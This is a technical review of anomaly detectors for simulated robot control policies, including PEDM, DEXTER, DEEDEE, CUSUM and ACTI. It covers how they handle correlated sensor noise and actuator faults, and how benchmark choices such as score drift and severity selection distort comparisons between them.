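Predicting a variance helps only if the assumed distribution is roughly right. Suppose a robot's foot normally either grips and moves by 0 or slips and moves by 0.2. A single Gaussian fitted to these outcomes is centred on 0.1, a movement that never occurs in normal operation. A fault that makes the foot move by exactly 0.1 would therefore look normal. PEDM can avoid this if different networks in the ensemble learn different outcomes, but nothing ensures that they will. A quantile network can represent both outcomes and assign very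 little probability to movements between them.

Missing information causes similar errors. If a delivery robot's state does not include the weight of its load, the robot can respond differently to the same command on each trip, and nothing in the state explains why. Memory can help, because the model can estimate the weight from how the robot moved in earlier steps. PEDM has no memory, and Haider and colleagues tested it only on tasks where the policy receives the full state.

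### Commanded and executed actions

A monitor often receives only the commanded action, which can help it detect actuator faults. If a lander's left engine sticks on when the policy commands the main engine, a dynamics model given that command predicts that the craft will slow down. The craft turns instead, so the prediction error is large. If the model were given the executed action, a good model would predict the turn correctly and the monitor would miss the fault.

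The monitor cannot identify the cause of a prediction error. A stuck engine, a gust of wind and a shifted load can all produce the same gap between expected and observed movement. Recording both the commanded and the executed action would distinguish the stuck engine from the other two, since a mismatch between the two actions points to the actuator. A stuck actuator also produces no error while the policy commands the action the actuator is stuck on.

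Many machines do not execute commands exactly, even in normal operation. A motor may respond late, or a safety limit may reduce a large command. If these effects are in the clean data, the model can learn them as part of the dynamics. If they vary with something the monitor does not record, such as battery charge, they increase the normal prediction error, which hides small faults.

### Dynamics from camera images

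Predicting images is harder than predicting a few physical quantities. If a model places a one-pixel ball one pixel away from its true position, the squared error is the same as if it had placed the ball on the other side of the screen. Shadows and background movement add errors unrelated to the machine.

The Breakout results show some of this difficulty. Mittag and colleagues used a fixed random projection to compress 1,600 binary pixel values into 128 numbers, which they gave to every detector. PEDM averaged 0.805 over the four common perturbations, barely above Mahalanobis distance at 0.797. For scaled dynamics, PEDM scored 0.727 and Mahalanobis distance scored 0.835, the reverse of the Acrobot result. However, the scaled-dynamics fault on Breakout alters the observations that the policy receives, so it does not test a change in physics alone.

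A network pretrained on many images can provide a better representation. In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) use such a network to compress camera images. They then train a world model, a dynamics model that predicts future sensor readings, on the compressed images, joint positions and actions from normal runs. Their model has fewer than 600,000 trainable parameters because the pretrained network does much of the image processing.

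Ward and colleagues tested it on Push-T, a simulated task in which a policy pushes a T-shaped block into a slot. They trained on 1,028 normal runs, then made the policy fail by colouring the block orange or green, or by reducing or removing friction, with 512 runs for each change. The model's predicted uncertainty was generally higher than normal in all four cases.

Uncertainty can reveal a change in friction here because the model's input covers several recent steps. When the block slides too far, that movement soon becomes part of the input, which is then unlike anything in the training data. Disagreement between models that take only the current state and action as input lacks this advantage. But the colour results show that an image-based monitor also responds to appearance, so the operator cannot tell from an alarm whether the block looks different or moves differently.

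Some newer detectors use a world model's internal features instead of its prediction error. In *Foresight* (2026), a video model predicts the features that should follow from the policy's next sequence of actions, and the detector computes a failure score from them. *FARM* (2026) compresses the internal state of a frozen world model into 32 numbers and trains a detector on them. Both can learn which unusual predictions tend to precede failure, but they need examples of failed runs. FoMo-FD avoids that need, according to the survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), by learning only the normal short-term dynamics of surgical robots, as PEDM does for physical states.

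## Window statistics and sequential tests

A fault can leave a clear pattern over time even when every reading stays within its normal range. If dust settles on a robot's camera lens, the error in each frame may be no larger than ordinary sensor noise, but it is consistently in the same direction from frame to frame. Nasvytis and colleagues use this example to argue that detectors that score one state or transition at a time use too little of the record.

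Nasvytis and colleagues criticize the tests, scores and alarm rules of earlier work. Earlier benchmarks injected noise that was independent at each step or changed a constant such as gravity, and one-step detectors are well suited to both. Prediction error may not reveal a disturbance that is correlated over time, because the disturbance may have little effect on any single transition. An alarm rule that judges each score separately also ignores earlier scores, although twenty slightly high scores in a row are much stronger evidence than one. An attacker could exploit this weakness, they add, with perturbations that are correlated over time.

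### Same variance, different order

Suppose a sensor's error takes these values over eight steps:

- Sequence A: +1, +1, +1, +1, −1, −1, −1, −1
- Sequence B: +1, +1, −1, +1, −1, −1, −1, +1

Both sequences have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A detector that scores each value separately gives both the same eight scores in a different order. The sequences differ in their autocorrelation, which is the correlation between a series and its own earlier values. The average product of neighbouring values is 5/7, or 0.71, in sequence A and −0.14 in sequence B. Simpler statistics also separate the two if they cover several steps. For example, the halves of sequence A have means of +1 and −1, while those of sequence B have means of +0.5 and −0.5.

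Nasvytis and colleagues generate such noise with an autoregressive process, in which each value depends on earlier ones. If εₜ is a fresh random number at step t, their three kinds of noise are

- uncorrelated: Yₜ = εₜ
- one-step correlation: Yₜ = φYₜ₋₁ + εₜ
- two-step correlation: Yₜ = φYₜ₋₂ + εₜ

They illustrate the last two with φ = 0.95. The noise is uncorrelated before onset and correlated afterwards. With two-step correlation, neighbouring noise values remain independent, so the noise in a single pair of consecutive readings has the same distribution as before the fault.

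This holds only if the variance stays the same. Nasvytis and colleagues say that the fault changes the correlation of the noise but not its magnitude, yet their formulas would increase the variance about tenfold at φ = 0.95 unless εₜ is scaled down. Some of their results suggest that they did scale it down.

### DEXTER and the isolation forest

DEXTER, short for "Detection via Extraction of Time Series Representations", scores the last ten states together:

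1. Cut the clean episodes into windows of ten steps.
2. For each state variable separately, compute a long list of statistics for every window. The list includes the minimum, maximum and median, the number of peaks, the autocorrelation at several lags, and measures of frequency and regularity.
3. Fit one isolation forest per state variable to these lists.
4. In deployment, compute the same statistics for the latest ten states, score each variable with its own forest, and average the scores.

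An isolation forest finds points that are easy to separate from the rest. To grow one tree, the algorithm draws a random sample of the training points, picks a feature at random, and splits the sample at a random value between that feature's minimum and maximum. It then splits each part in the same way. With the values 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 2.0, the first split has a 1.6/1.9, or 84 per cent, chance of falling between 0.4 and 2.0, which isolates 2.0 immediately. Isolating 0.2 takes at least two splits, one on each side.

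An isolation forest usually scores a point as 2^(−L/c), where L is the number of splits needed to isolate the point, averaged over many random trees, and c is the number expected for a typical point. In trees grown from 256 points, c is about 10.2, so a point that averages four splits scores 0.76 and a typical point scores 0.5. Running time grows linearly with the amount of data.

DEXTER grows its trees only from clean windows, so every split lies within the clean range. A statistic just above that range and one a thousand times larger follow the same path and get the same score. The score can therefore show that a window is unusual, but not how far outside the clean range it lies.

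Nasvytis and colleagues used many statistics because they did not want to guess which faults would occur. Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, count 794 statistics per window, all computed from ten readings. If a fault changes only ten of these statistics, about 1 per cent of random splits use one of the ten, which weakens the signal. DEXTER also ignores the actions and treats each variable separately. If one of two related sensors starts to lag behind the other, each sensor's own history still looks normal, so DEXTER misses the fault. Nasvytis and colleagues did not test noise that is correlated across variables, which they list as a limitation.

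### The cumulative-sum test

Even a good window score varies from step to step, so an engineer may want to add up evidence before raising an alarm. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954, does this with one stored number. In the form that Mittag and colleagues give, the update is

gₜ = max(0, gₜ₋₁ + eₜ − ν − k),

where eₜ is the monitored quantity, ν is its clean average and k is a small allowance called the slack. The monitor raises an alarm when gₜ exceeds a threshold. On clean data the slack pulls the sum down at every step, and the maximum with zero stops it from falling so low that a later fault would have to make up the difference. To catch shifts in both directions, the monitor runs a second sum with the signs reversed.

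The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* sets k to half the shift that the engineer wants to detect quickly. This is because, for Gaussian readings with a standard deviation of 1, the log-likelihood ratio of a mean of δ to a mean of 0, given a reading x, is δ(x − δ/2). Each reading above δ/2 is therefore evidence for the shift, and each reading below it is evidence against.

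In the example below, the clean mean is 0, the standard deviation is 1, k is 0.5 and the alarm threshold is 4. The fault begins at step 3. In one case it raises every later reading by about one standard deviation, and in the other it produces a single spike.

| Step | Reading, sustained shift | Sum | Reading, single spike | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.9 | 0 | −0.9 | 0 |
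| 3 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 2.2 | −0.7 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 0.9 | 2.6 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 7 | 1.5 | 3.6 | −0.4 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 4.2 (alarm) | 0.1 | 0.7 |

No single reading in the sustained shift exceeds 3, so a rule that flags readings above 3 would miss the shift. That rule would catch the spike immediately, whereas the CUSUM rises with the spike and then falls back without raising an alarm. JMP's *Cumulative Sum Control Charts*, a guide for quality engineers, recommends CUSUM charts for small, sustained shifts and says that charts which judge each measurement by itself detect sudden shifts of two or three standard deviations but not shifts of one.

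When the readings are independent and Gaussian, the CUSUM with the settings above raises a false alarm about once in 340 steps on clean data, the same rate as a threshold of 2.75 on single readings. After a shift of one standard deviation, the CUSUM takes about 8 steps on average to raise an alarm, while the single-reading threshold takes about 25.

A controller's raw readings do not fit these assumptions because they change throughout a normal episode. For example, a lander's altitude starts well above its average and ends well below it, so the cumulative sum can grow large without any fault. Prediction errors and other anomaly scores usually make better inputs. A CUSUM on raw states did poorly when Mittag and colleagues retested it in 2026.

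### Adding the sum to DEXTER

DEXTER+C applies a CUSUM to DEXTER's scores. It estimates the average score from half of a held-out set of clean episodes. It then finds the highest sum reached in each episode of the other half, and sets the threshold so that only a chosen share of these peaks exceed it. Nasvytis and colleagues aimed for false alarms in 1 per cent of clean episodes.

They left out the slack, so the engineer has one less setting to choose. But without slack, nothing steadily lowers the sum on clean data, so it wanders, and its peaks grow with the length of the episode. A threshold chosen on 200-step episodes will cause more false alarms on a machine that runs for 2,000 steps.

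The pseudocode also resets the sum to zero in deployment but not in calibration. A sum without the reset never peaks higher than one with it, so the threshold is too low. If the clean scores behaved like independent noise, the false-alarm rate would be about 2 per cent instead of the intended 1 per cent.

The classical optimality results for CUSUM don't cover DEXTER+C, although Nasvytis and colleagues describe CUSUM as information-theoretically optimal. These results assume independent observations with known distributions before and after the change. Consecutive DEXTER windows share nine of their ten steps, and nobody knows the distribution that an unforeseen fault will produce.

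### DEXTER and PEDM on correlated noise

Nasvytis and colleagues built three kinds of test. In the simplest, the detector receives only a single stream of noise. In the second, noise corrupts the controller's observations. In the third, noise alters the true state before each transition, which changes the dynamics.

For the last two, they chose noise levels that reduced the reward by about 1, 25 and 50 per cent, and trained a policy at each level. Uncorrelated noise was part of normal operation, so a detector could not identify the fault from the presence of noise alone. They used CartPole, Acrobot and Reacher, but dropped Acrobot from the state-noise test because the noise tended to raise the reward. The fault began at a random step and lasted until the end of the episode.

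The baselines were PEDM and two statistical changepoint detectors, which look for a sudden change in a data stream. OCD tests each variable for a shift in its mean at several scales and combines the results. Hock Peng Chan's detector looks for a change in a few of many parallel streams. The table averages the published AUROCs over noise levels and both kinds of correlation.

| Test | DEXTER | PEDM | OCD | Chan |
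|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Observation noise, CartPole | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Observation noise, Acrobot | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Observation noise, Reacher | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| State noise, CartPole | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| State noise, Reacher | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

DEXTER scored highest in 30 of the 32 individual settings. PEDM did barely better than guessing in most of them, as expected from the argument about correlated noise. In the noise-only test, a dynamics model can learn only that the next value is unpredictable with a certain variance. Correlated noise with the same variance therefore produces prediction errors that look normal.

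On Reacher with observation noise, PEDM scored 0.81 to 0.87 for one-step correlation but only 0.50 to 0.51 for two-step correlation. A model that predicts each reading from the one before it can in principle detect a new correlation between neighbouring readings, but not one that skips a step. The near-chance results also suggest that the variance stayed constant, since a tenfold increase should have raised the prediction errors. DEXTER also scored only 0.60 to 0.63 for two-step correlation, even though its windows include both correlated readings.

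DEXTER+C usually raised alarms much sooner than a version of PEDM with the same kind of CUSUM. With observation noise on CartPole, DEXTER+C took between 13 and 23 steps to raise an alarm, against 79 to 199 for PEDM. In the noise-only test, DEXTER+C took 20 and 28 steps, while PEDM averaged 200, the value recorded when no alarm comes before the end of an episode. Adding up PEDM's scores could not help there, because the fault had not raised them. With one-step state noise on Reacher, however, DEXTER+C averaged between 194 and 199 steps, so it almost never detected the fault in time.

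These AUROCs are two-sided, which can inflate any detector's result. Nasvytis and colleagues report the larger of the AUROC and 1 minus the AUROC, so a detector with an AUROC of 0.3 appears in the tables with 0.7. That detector's scores fall when the fault begins, so a monitor that alarms on high scores would miss the fault. Because no result can fall below 0.5, an average of 0.57 over several settings may reflect chance alone.

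### The older disturbances

Nasvytis and colleagues also tested PEDM and DEXTER on the disturbances Haider and colleagues designed, such as scaled actions, heavier limbs and outside forces. On the severe versions, PEDM averaged 0.96 in CartPole and 0.89 in Reacher, while DEXTER averaged 0.62 and 0.68. PEDM with a CUSUM raised an alarm within 3 steps on average on severe CartPole disturbances, while DEXTER+C took at least 50.

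The order reversed on the minor versions, where DEXTER averaged 0.75 in CartPole and 0.73 in Reacher, and PEDM averaged 0.65 and 0.64. Nasvytis and colleagues attribute the pattern to DEXTER's need for a longer window. That need explains a slow response to a severe disturbance, but not why DEXTER separates a 1 per cent change from normal operation better than it separates a drastic one.

DEXTER's ten results on minor disturbances all lie between 0.71 and 0.76, although the disturbances have little in common and barely affect the policy. This may be because DEXTER's score changes over the course of any episode. The test compares steps after onset with earlier steps, so such a trend would look like detection. If so, these results are weak evidence about DEXTER's sensitivity.

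Nasvytis and colleagues suggest running a window detector and a one-step detector together. This makes sense in their tests, because each detector misses faults that the other catches. The case for replacing PEDM with DEXTER is weaker, and DEXTER performed slightly worse than PEDM when Mittag and colleagues retested both on other faults in 2026.

### DEEDEE's two statistics

Aljaafari and colleagues ask whether DEXTER needs its hundreds of statistics. Their detector, DEEDEE, keeps the isolation forests and the averaging but computes only two numbers per window for each state variable. The abstract calls these an episode-wise mean and a similarity to a summary of the training data, which suggests that the detector has to wait for an episode to finish. The method described in the paper does not. It uses the mean of the last ten readings and the similarity

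s · exp(−d/σ²),

where d is the sum of the squared differences between the latest reading and the nine before it, and s and σ are settings. The comparison stays within the window, and the training data enter only through the isolation forests. DEEDEE can therefore give its first score as soon as it has ten readings and update it at every step.

Neither statistic measures autocorrelation, and Aljaafari and colleagues leave open why DEEDEE detects correlated noise. Part of the reason is that averages and differences over a window depend on how its readings are correlated. The figures below are for pure noise with variance 1 and φ = 0.95.

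| Noise | Standard deviation of the ten-step mean | Average of d |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated | 0.32 | 18 |
| One-step correlation | 0.92 | 4 |
| Two-step correlation | 0.68 | 11 |

Correlated errors add up in the mean instead of mostly cancelling, as uncorrelated errors do. Correlated noise also keeps the latest reading closer to the earlier ones, which makes d smaller. Both effects are weaker for two-step correlation. DEEDEE's published scores fit this, since it did better on the one-step version in all six comparisons with observation noise.

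Aljaafari and colleagues report an average AUROC gain of about 5 percentage points over DEXTER in one group of tests. The table averages their results for CartPole and Reacher with correlated noise and for Pusher and Reacher with the older disturbances.

| Tests | DEEDEE | DEXTER | PEDM | Mean only | Similarity only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation noise (12 settings) | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
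| State noise (12 settings) | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Older disturbances (20 settings) | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.61 |

The gain of 5 points comes from the observation-noise tests, mostly on Reacher, where DEEDEE gained 8 points, compared with 2 on CartPole. With state noise, the gain was 9 points. On the older disturbances, DEEDEE did about 3 points worse than DEXTER. This gap is uncertain because DEXTER's two results for body mass on Reacher are identical to those for Pusher and higher than those Nasvytis and colleagues published for Reacher. With the published values, the gap is a little over 1 point.

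The comparison has other weaknesses. On correlated noise, every result for the rival detectors matches the earlier paper to two decimal places, so Aljaafari and colleagues probably reused the old results and may have tested DEEDEE on different episodes. They also tuned σ on 100 further episodes. If those episodes contained faults, DEEDEE benefited from fault data that DEXTER did not have. They say that DEEDEE beat PEDM in all 12 observation-noise settings, but on Reacher with strong one-step noise, PEDM scored 0.87 and DEEDEE scored 0.82.

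The similarity alone still matched DEXTER on observation noise, and either statistic alone beat DEXTER on state noise. This is good evidence that DEXTER's other statistics add little on these faults, but weaker evidence about faults in general, since the similarity alone was close to chance on the older Reacher disturbances.

The claimed 600-fold reduction in compute compares DEEDEE's training time with DEXTER's. On 45 Pusher episodes of 100 steps each, DEEDEE trained in about 2 seconds and DEXTER in 20 minutes, a factor of roughly 550 to 600. PEDM took 4 minutes, about 110 times as long as DEEDEE. Aljaafari and colleagues also mention a reduction in arithmetic operations, but they measured only training time. DEEDEE should need little compute at run time too, because each new reading requires only a mean, nine squared differences and one pass through a forest for each state variable.

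## How detector comparisons go wrong

Detector rankings can reverse from one study to another, even on the same task. DEXTER beat PEDM in almost every test that Nasvytis and colleagues ran on correlated noise, but finished slightly behind it when Mittag and colleagues compared fifteen detectors on six tasks. Kernel density came third of eight detectors in OOD-RL-Bench but fourteenth of fifteen in the six-task study. On LunarLander, PEDM scored 0.874 across nine perturbations, while a detector that uses averages, spreads and step-to-step differences over a window scored 0.839. In the later study, which used four perturbations, PEDM scored 0.885 and the same detector scored 0.913.

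Some of this conflict is genuine, because an average depends on which faults it includes. The rest comes from choices about the test, such as which clean steps to compare with the anomalous ones, how severe to make each fault, and how many policies to train.

### Scores that rise with the clock

A detector that ignores the lander and outputs the number of steps since the episode began gets an AUROC of 1 when steps before and after a fault are compared within the same episode. If the fault starts at step 166, every step from then on scores higher than every step before it, even if the fault has no effect.

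Real detectors have a milder form of this problem, called score drift. Learned models' errors tend to rise late in an episode, particularly around contact with the ground. Starting the fault at a random time doesn't solve this, because the anomalous steps still come after the normal ones in each episode.

OOD-RL-Bench includes a null test that measures how much drift in a detector's scores affects its AUROC. Mittag and colleagues took clean LunarLander flights, labelled every step from 166 onwards as anomalous, and computed the AUROC as usual. Because the flights contained no real anomalies, a detector without drift should score about 0.5. PEDM, ensemble disagreement, Mahalanobis distance, CUSUM and the window detector all scored between 0.64 and 0.68.

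The worst result, 0.812, came from a Lyapunov-divergence detector, which measures how quickly similar trajectories separate. It finds the stretch of clean data most like the current one and follows both for several steps. If the distance between them goes from 0.1 to 0.4, it has grown by a factor of 4. The score is the average logarithm of these growth factors.

Drift can also make a detector look worse than it is. Kernel density's result on the null test was 0.376, so its anomaly scores tended to fall during a normal flight. The start of the descent probably varies more between flights than the final approach, which would leave early states with fewer close neighbours in the clean data. This fall would lower the detector's result in a before-and-after comparison.

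When Mittag and colleagues compared time steps before and after the fault began, the Lyapunov detector had an average AUROC of 0.901, close to PEDM's 0.935. When they compared the same time steps in faulty and clean flights, its AUROC fell to 0.539, while PEDM's was 0.874. Most of the Lyapunov detector's apparent skill in the first comparison came from differences in elapsed flight time.

A simpler correction would subtract the null result from the original AUROC and add 0.5. Mittag and colleagues report this corrected score as a diagnostic, but it can understate a good detector's performance. If a detector separates faulty from clean steps perfectly and has a null result of 0.65, the correction lowers its score from 1.0 to 0.85.

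In the six-task study, eight of the fifteen detectors that Mittag and colleagues compared failed the null test, including PEDM and ACTI. ACTI failed even though it was calibrated at each time step to remove drift. DEXTER passed, which is some evidence that drift does not explain its surprisingly good results on 1 per cent disturbances. However, those results came from CartPole and Reacher, which were not among the six tasks.

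### The same step in a clean episode

Matched-time comparison removes the advantage a detector gets when its score rises over time even without a fault. Suppose a detector averages 1.0 before onset and gives 2.1 at step 300 of a faulty flight. If it gives 2.0 at step 300 of a clean flight with the same random seed, the fault accounts for only 0.1 of the increase. The experimenter collects the scores from every step after the fault's onset time in both flights and computes the AUROC from the two sets. The stopwatch, whose score is just the elapsed time, produces identical sets and gets an AUROC of 0.5.

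Drift can still lower a detector's result, because AUROC compares every faulty score with every clean score, including those from other time steps. Suppose the clean scores are 1 at step 300 and 3 at step 400, and a fault raises each by 1. The faulty score at step 300 is then 2, which is lower than the clean score at step 400, so only three of the four faulty-clean pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.75. This may be why calibrating ACTI at each time step still improved its matched-time AUROC.

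A live fault also complicates comparison because the clean and faulty flights diverge after onset. At step 300, the clean lander may be resting on the pad while a stuck engine keeps the faulty one in the air. A detector that scores flying higher than resting will separate them, but it would give the same high score to a healthy lander that arrived late.

Mittag and colleagues count such consequences deliberately. This is reasonable for a monitor that only has to report that something is wrong, but it means the AUROC partly measures how much the fault changed the flight's timing. An experimenter could instead match steps by altitude and speed, but that would fail once the faulty lander reached states that no clean flight contains, which is when a monitor is most needed.

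The six-task study also tested whether the remaining separation could be due to chance by randomly swapping the "faulty" and "clean" labels in blocks of 25 steps, 1,000 times. All fifteen detectors did significantly better with the real labels, including the Lyapunov detector, which had the lowest average AUROC at 0.630. This shows that the scores carry a signal, but not whether the signal for a live fault comes from the fault itself or from the altered timing.

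### Choosing how hard the test is

A researcher can also change the result by choosing the severity of the shift. On LunarLander with scaled dynamics, PEDM's AUROC rises from 0.608 at a severity of 0.1 to 0.927 at 0.8. Severity also changes the gap between detectors. In the six-task study, ACTI led PEDM by 0.923 to 0.827 at the weakest level, but by only about 0.01 to 0.02 at the strongest levels. A researcher who picked the severity after seeing these results could make ACTI's lead look large or negligible.

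Mittag and colleagues therefore fixed the severities before running any detector:

1. They ran a pilot policy with each perturbation at a range of severities, using 20 random seeds.
2. They measured how much each severity changed the data, for example by the typical difference between faulty and clean states.
3. They fitted a curve to these measurements that could rise or stay level but never fall.
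4. They chose five levels, at roughly 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 per cent of the largest effect they could achieve.

A perturbation was excluded from a task if its effect clearly shrank as severity increased, if it had too few distinct levels, or if the simulation became unstable. A fault tied to one action was also excluded if the policy met the fault's trigger condition on fewer than 20 per cent or more than 80 per cent of clean steps.

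Delayed observations failed the first of these conditions on all three walking tasks, probably because a gait repeats. If a stride takes eight timesteps, a delay of eight changes the data less than a delay of four, because it shows the legs almost where they currently are instead of in the opposite position.

The levels are comparable only within one task and perturbation. They also come from a single pilot policy, so the same setting may affect the policies in the main experiment differently.

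### What four perturbations leave out

Nine perturbations on six tasks make 54 combinations, of which 39 qualified.

| Perturbation | Tasks where it qualified |
|---|---|
| Sensor noise, dropped readings, regime switch, stuck actuator | All six |
| Correlation break | All except Acrobot |
| Scaled dynamics, gradual drift | LunarLander, Acrobot, Breakout |
| Delayed observations | LunarLander, Breakout |
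| Action-conditioned dynamics | Acrobot, Breakout |

The main ranking uses only the four perturbations in the first row, so that every task contributes the same faults. Three corrupt recorded sensor data, the fourth is a stuck actuator, and none changes the laws of motion. Haider and colleagues designed PEDM for changes in the dynamics and excluded sensor noise from their definition of "out of distribution", so most of this ranking covers faults PEDM was not meant to detect.

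The gap is widest on the walking tasks, which most resemble real robots. No change in the physics qualified on HalfCheetah, Ant or Humanoid, so the study gives no evidence about which detector would flag a heavier load or a worn joint in those tasks.

Mittag and colleagues originally required at least six qualifying perturbations per task. The three walking tasks had only five each, and excluding them would have halved the number of tasks in the study, so the researchers lowered the minimum to four. They made this change before testing any detector, so it could not have favoured one.

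### Ten policies and three planned comparisons

A detector may work well on one trained policy and poorly on another, because each policy flies differently. More episodes from the same policy do not reveal this variation. Suppose a detector's AUROC has a standard deviation of 0.03 between policies and 0.10 between episodes of one policy. With 200 episodes from a single policy, the standard error for an average policy is 0.031, but a calculation that ignores the variation between policies gives 0.007. Spreading the 200 episodes evenly over ten policies reduces the standard error to 0.012.

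The six-task study trained ten policies per task and kept all of them, regardless of performance. Each policy had its own clean data and fitted detectors. The confidence intervals are calculated across policies rather than episodes, so they reflect variation between training runs. They don't reflect variation between training methods, because all ten policies for a task were trained the same way.

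Fifteen detectors form 105 pairs. If all the detectors were equally good, about five pairs would still differ at the 5 per cent significance level by chance. Mittag and colleagues limited this risk by choosing three comparisons in advance: ACTI with PEDM, with its forward-only version, and with a version that ignores the action. For each comparison, they randomly reversed the sign of each policy's difference and counted how often the average difference was as large as the one observed. They also corrected for making three comparisons.

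With these safeguards, the apparent benefit of using the action shrank. Detectors that used it led state-only detectors by 0.09 in a pilot with one policy and a before-and-after comparison, but by only 0.010 in the main study. Drift may explain part of the fall. In the null test, ACTI's scores drifted significantly while those of its state-only version did not, so a before-and-after comparison would have inflated ACTI's result more. But the main study changed both the comparison and the number of policies, so how much each contributed to the fall is unknown.

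Mittag and colleagues say they fixed the three comparisons before seeing any detector's results, but the pilot had already compared detectors with and without the action. Unless they fixed the comparisons before the pilot, they planned that one with some knowledge of the likely answer. The main study also found a gain, which was much smaller than the pilot's but still statistically significant.

### The earlier benchmarks

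The earlier benchmarks had few of these safeguards, and OOD-RL-Bench itself had only some of them.

| | Danesh and Fern | Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro | Mittag and colleagues, LunarLander | Mittag and colleagues, six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of clean steps | Before onset in the same episode | Unaltered version of the task | Same steps of a clean flight | Same steps of a clean episode |
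| Choice of severity | Pilot tests on the policy | Versions where the policy failed | Preset for each perturbation | Measured effect on the data |
| Repetition | One policy per task | Up to five trials | One policy | Ten policies per task |
| Main result | Average over episodes | Best trial | Average over episodes | Average over policies |

Danesh and Fern computed the AUROC within each episode, so drift could have raised or lowered their results. Their detector scores prediction error, as does PEDM, whose scores drifted upwards in the null test on LunarLander. Their averages are precise because they ran many episodes, but they cover only one policy per task. Their choice of severities was sounder, because they ran pilot tests to find faults that would not make the policy fail at once. The choice therefore depended on the policy's behaviour rather than the detector's.

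Haider and colleagues, and later Nasvytis and colleagues, also compared steps after onset with earlier ones. This does not overturn PEDM's large lead on CartPole, because a null result like the one on LunarLander would not explain an AUROC of 0.96. The smaller gaps between detectors in those studies are less reliable.

Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro compared altered tasks with unaltered ones, which avoids the before-and-after problem. But they tested only alterations that made the policy fail, and a CartPole episode ends when the pole falls, so the anomalous steps may have come mostly from early in an episode, while the clean steps covered all of it. Drift would then have affected the comparison in the opposite direction.

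Reporting the best trial also favours methods whose results vary more between trials. If results follow a Gaussian distribution, the best of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. For CartPole with the longer pole, the standard deviation was 0.089 for DropConnect and 0.064 for the ensemble. Reporting the best of five would therefore add about 0.10 on average to DropConnect's result and 0.07 to the ensemble's, even though their mean results were almost equal.

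### How much weight the 2026 results can bear

Both 2026 studies are preprints by the same three authors, and the second tests their own detector, ACTI. They also wrote the DEXTER implementation used in that comparison. They had worked with the nine perturbations before publishing ACTI, so they knew what kinds of fault it would face. ACTI averages its scores over time while PEDM does not, which may account for most of ACTI's lead.

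However, they reported that the reverse model, their original idea, brought no detectable benefit over the forward-only version. They could have left out that comparison if they had only wanted to promote ACTI. They also released the benchmark's code, the LunarLander policy and the full results, so other groups can rerun the tests with their own versions of the detectors.

All the tests took place in simulation, with one fault at a time and an onset fixed a third of the way through the episode. They did not include real sensor noise or worn hardware. Mittag and colleagues also warn that a public set of faults lets developers tune new detectors to it, and recommend testing on kinds of fault the developers have not seen.

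## Which detector suits which perturbation

Mittag and colleagues tested most families of detector on the same perturbations in two 2026 studies. One tested eight detectors on nine perturbations of a single LunarLander policy's flights. The other tested fifteen detectors on six tasks (LunarLander, Acrobot, Breakout and three walking robots) and based its main ranking on the four perturbations that qualified on every task.

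The table gives mean matched-time AUROCs. A dash means that the study did not include the detector.

| Detector | LunarLander, nine perturbations | Six tasks, four perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| ACTI | – | 0.958 |
| ACTI plus a state-action distance | – | 0.957 |
| ACTI without the action | – | 0.949 |
| PEDM | 0.874 | 0.917 |
| Prediction error of one model | – | 0.911 |
| DEXTER | – | 0.905 |
| DEXTER+C | – | 0.900 |
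| Window features | 0.839 | 0.898 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 0.864 |
| State-action distance alone | – | 0.862 |
| Autoencoder | 0.705 | 0.861 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 0.827 |
| CUSUM on raw states | 0.495 | 0.740 |
| Kernel density | 0.730 | 0.715 |
| Lyapunov divergence | 0.539 | 0.630 |

Detectors that check a prediction against the outcome rank highest in both columns, and they take the first five places in the six-task study. The "window features" detector computes averages, spreads and step-to-step differences over recent readings. It does nearly as well as DEXTER with far fewer statistics.

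The ranking depends heavily on a few perturbations. PEDM's lead of 0.035 over window features on LunarLander comes almost entirely from delayed observations (0.697 against 0.533) and action-conditioned dynamics (0.636 against 0.489), which neither detector detects well. Both average 0.933 over the other seven perturbations. Kernel density ranks third because of its scores on the regime switch and the stuck actuator, and it averages only about 0.66 on the remaining seven.

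How well a detector works depends on the machine as well as the perturbation. On the four common perturbations, Mahalanobis distance scored 0.645 on Acrobot and 0.959 on Humanoid, and window features scored 0.698 and 0.974. PEDM varied much less, from 0.904 to 0.981. This is probably because Acrobot's two links swing through most of the positions they can reach, so a corrupted reading often resembles another clean state, while a dynamics model can learn Acrobot's simple physics well. A walking Humanoid repeats one gait within a small part of its state space, so many disturbances push its readings outside that part.

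### Perturbations against families

The next table combines the two studies. The first four rows come from the LunarLander study, which reports scores only for the leading or fastest detectors on each fault. A dash in those rows means the score was not reported. The other five rows come from the six-task study and are averages over five levels of severity. "One model" is the prediction error of a single dynamics model.

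| Perturbation | Mahalanobis | Kernel density | Autoencoder | Disagreement | One model | PEDM | Window features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise (LunarLander) | – | – | – | – | – | – | 0.999 |
| Dropped readings (LunarLander) | – | – | – | – | – | – | 0.998 |
| Regime switch (LunarLander) | 0.981 | 0.997 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Stuck actuator (LunarLander) | 0.889 | 0.919 | – | – | – | – | – |
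| Correlation break (LunarLander) | 0.600 | 0.647 | 0.664 | 0.668 | 0.898 | 0.932 | 0.940 |
| Scaled dynamics (Acrobot) | 0.537 | 0.554 | 0.539 | 0.587 | 0.868 | 0.948 | 0.621 |
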